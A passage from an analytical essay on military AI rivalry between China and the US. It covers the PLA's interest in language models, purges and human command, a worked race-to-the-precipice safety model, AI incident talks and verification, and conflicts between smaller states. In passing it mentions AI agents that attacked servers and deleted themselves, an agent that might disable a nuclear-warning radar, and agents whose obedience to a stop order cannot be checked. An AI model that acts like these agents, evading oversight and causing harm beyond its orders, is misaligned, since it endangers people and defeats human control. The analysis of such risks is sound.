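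This evidence shows more about what PLA units wanted than about what they received or whether it worked. The notices leave out classified projects, and those from 2023 and 2024 are no longer online for others to check. McFaul and Bresnick also use their findings to argue for limits on chip sales to China, though they acknowledge that the documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. Chinese military academics are open about their interest in language models. Defense One (2025) reports that researchers at the National Defence University call the models pivotal to military operations, for tasks such as analysing intelligence and writing code.

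### Distrust of machines and distrust of generals

Casawi's account illustrates the range of command styles with two of Mao Zedong's generals, the bold Peng Dehuai and the careful Lin Biao. Mao purged Peng in 1959, and Lin died in a plane crash in 1971 after an alleged plot against Mao. Chinese leaders have had real or perceived reasons to fear capable commanders.

The Party divided authority in each PLA unit between a commander and a political officer. According to *Building the Next Generation of Chinese Military Leaders*, the two share responsibility for orders as equals. An agent that issued orders by itself would bypass both of them.

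Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted articles in the army's official newspaper, the PLA Daily, stating that a human commander has the final authority over operations that use AI. There were 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Over the same years, the number of articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share that insisted on human command grew only from 4.7% to 6.1%.

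The newspaper defends human command mostly with military reasons, such as the argument that only a person can bear responsibility for a war. In Lim's keyword count, these reasons outnumber appeals to the Party by more than 20 to one. Lim warns that an official newspaper shows what the institution is willing to commit to in public, not what officers privately think.

Probasco and colleagues found, however, that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. According to The Decoder, these Georgetown University analysts also warn that the PLA may be tempted to replace inexperienced officers with such software, which they regard as an escalation risk.

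Xi has made the shortage of experience worse. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. They were the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. When Lim wrote in August, only two of the commission's seven seats were filled, by Xi and by a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. Lim reads the purges and the turn to AI as two responses to the same distrust.

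He doubts that the substitution will work, because software that relies on officers' reports will reproduce any lies in them. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to report that everything is ready. Suppose the navy in the strait were run this way. On the evening of day 21, its agent counts 58 interceptors, two more than the 56 a withdrawal requires. If 12 of the 58 do not work because a frightened crew reported repairs it never made, the navy is already ten short. Systems that use sensor data, such as radar tracks, have less of this problem because they rely less on officers' reports.

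Lim found that none of some 57,000 PLA Daily articles on AI, command or Party control connected purges to bad data. He accepts that censorship could explain this, so officers may still understand the problem.

Xi can maintain Party control and still act on his distrust of generals by keeping every formal decision in human hands while software selects the options, as the Pentagon does with Agent Network. A purge could make this arrangement more dangerous, because an officer who wrongly overrules the software would bear the blame alone. The Party's rule would prevent software from formally holding command, but it offers much less protection against a general who always approves what the software selects.

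### A race between two teams

Rivalry could weaken such restraints on both sides. The standard model of how this happens comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system and does not mention armies.

Team i has a capability cᵢ, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level sᵢ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest cᵢ − sᵢ wins, so taking more precautions always slows a team down. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − sᵢ. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

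Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows anybody's capability, including its own. If both choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. Raising s by a tiny amount x makes a win safer, which is worth x/2. It also lowers the chance of winning by x/μ, and each lost win costs s − (1 − e)s = es. The gain and the loss balance when 1/2 = es/μ, so s = μ/(2e). The other cases work in a similar way. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its choice alone, the safety levels are:

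- neither team knows any capability: s = μ/(2e)
- each team knows only its own: s = c/(1 + e)
- both teams know both: the leader chooses s = (c₁ − c₂)/e

Safety never goes above 1, whatever the formula gives.

Let μ = 1 and e = 1, and let the teams' capabilities be 0.8 and 0.5. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, the stronger team wins, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses 0.4, and the risk is 60%. If each knows both capabilities, the stronger team chooses 0.3, and the risk is 70%. If it chose 0.4 instead, its score would be 0.4, and the weaker team could beat that with any safety level below 0.1. The weaker team would do so because it regards losing as no better than disaster.

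With e = 0.5, the risks in the same example fall to 0%, 47% and 40%. The table gives the average risk over all possible capabilities.

| What the teams know | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 2, e = 0.5 | μ = 2, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% | 19% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% | 23% | 42% |

More hostility raises the risk wherever the risk is not already zero. A larger μ lowers the risk, because winning then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that information is dangerous, and in every column the teams are safest when they know nothing. But in the first column, teams that know both capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own, because a team that knows it has a big lead can be careful and still win.

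The risk rises with the number of teams. With n teams and no knowledge, s = μ/(ne), so if μ = 1 and e = 1, five teams would each choose s = 0.2 and face a risk of 80%.

### Where armies differ from the teams

In the model, the winner's system goes into use as soon as it exists. Armies can pause between invention and deployment, as Jia's team did when it kept its AI commander in a laboratory. Hegseth's strategy aims to deploy new models within 30 days of release, which shortens the pause but does not remove it. The Chinese pause depends on a political rule unrelated to the software's safety, so it might survive pressure that would override a safety engineer's objections.

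The model also counts safety only as lost speed, but an agent that sends convoys into minefields loses battles. Suppose a more reliable agent fights better, and this makes up for half of the speed lost to each unit of safety. The score becomes c − s/2, which ranks the teams just as 2c − s would, so this has the same effect as doubling μ. With e = 1 and both capabilities known, the average risk falls from 67% to 42%.

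This is a real improvement, but only in the kinds of safety that help an army win. An army will readily fix an agent that wastes interceptors, but it has less reason to fix one that performs well in every exercise and would, once in a thousand operations, blind a radar that warns of nuclear attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were very competent, and their fault would not have shown up as lost battles.

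The race may also have no single finish line. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, giving up safety to get it makes little sense. But this argument is stronger for software that both sides keep improving than for war, where a few weeks' advantage could decide who controls an island. Leaders may also race because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that a lead will last.

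### What talks could change

The teams in the model cannot make agreements, though an agreement would help them a lot. In the example, the team with a capability of 0.8 wins however much the teams know, and it would also win if both chose complete safety, which would remove all risk. But the weaker team could then cheat and win by choosing any safety level below 0.7. At e = 1, a nearly 70% chance of success is better for it than certain defeat, so the two teams need a way to check that both are keeping the agreement.

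After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November. Both governments had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

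An incident channel could lower e slightly by making it less likely that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. Before American personnel prepared to board the Chinese ship in the spring, a call to Beijing might have clarified what the ship was carrying, although neither side would have had much reason to trust the other's answer. The channel would be least useful after an attack by an agent that had deleted itself.

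In the model, what the rivals tell each other matters as much as whether they talk. If they describe how far their systems have advanced, they may move from the top row of the table to the bottom one. Reports of failures and safeguards seem less risky to share, though a full account of how an agent broke into a server also reveals how good it is at breaking in. Probasco and colleagues favour talks about decision-support software. They think binding commitments are unlikely but the two sides might agree on minimum technical standards.

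Checking compliance is the hardest part. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked alike from outside, so experts built equipment that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has a comparable instrument for an AI model. An inspector who examined a planning agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could not tell whether it would obey an order to stop. Fujimoto and Benz therefore see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, in which countries tell each other what they are doing without agreeing to limits.

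### Smaller wars

The pressure to deploy may be strongest in wars that neither Washington nor Beijing is fighting directly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

They argue that such wars could make a loss of control more harmful in three ways. Time pressure and scarce resources favour deploying agents quickly over making them safe. In a long war, a government that has lost officials and officers may give their jobs and access to AI systems. When many people and machines from different countries are acting at once, it is harder to notice that an agent has gone wrong, work out whose it is and stop it.

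Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and decline to estimate a probability, because any number would be falsely precise. The first way depends on how much speed and ability an army gives up for safety, as does the race model. If armies give up little, or strongly prefer weapons that behave predictably, the effect could be weak. The second could reverse if AI helps overworked officials instead of replacing them. All three depend on smaller states and armed groups being able to get very capable agents.

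That last assumption looks easier to meet than the others, since Scout AI and the PLA have both turned to openly available models, and a militia could download the same ones. But the spread of technology that Kempkey and colleagues have documented so far mostly involves drones and people who know how to fly them. In Mexico, drone attacks by drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. There are reports that cartel members later joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn from its pilots, in which case they would have brought home human skill rather than AI.
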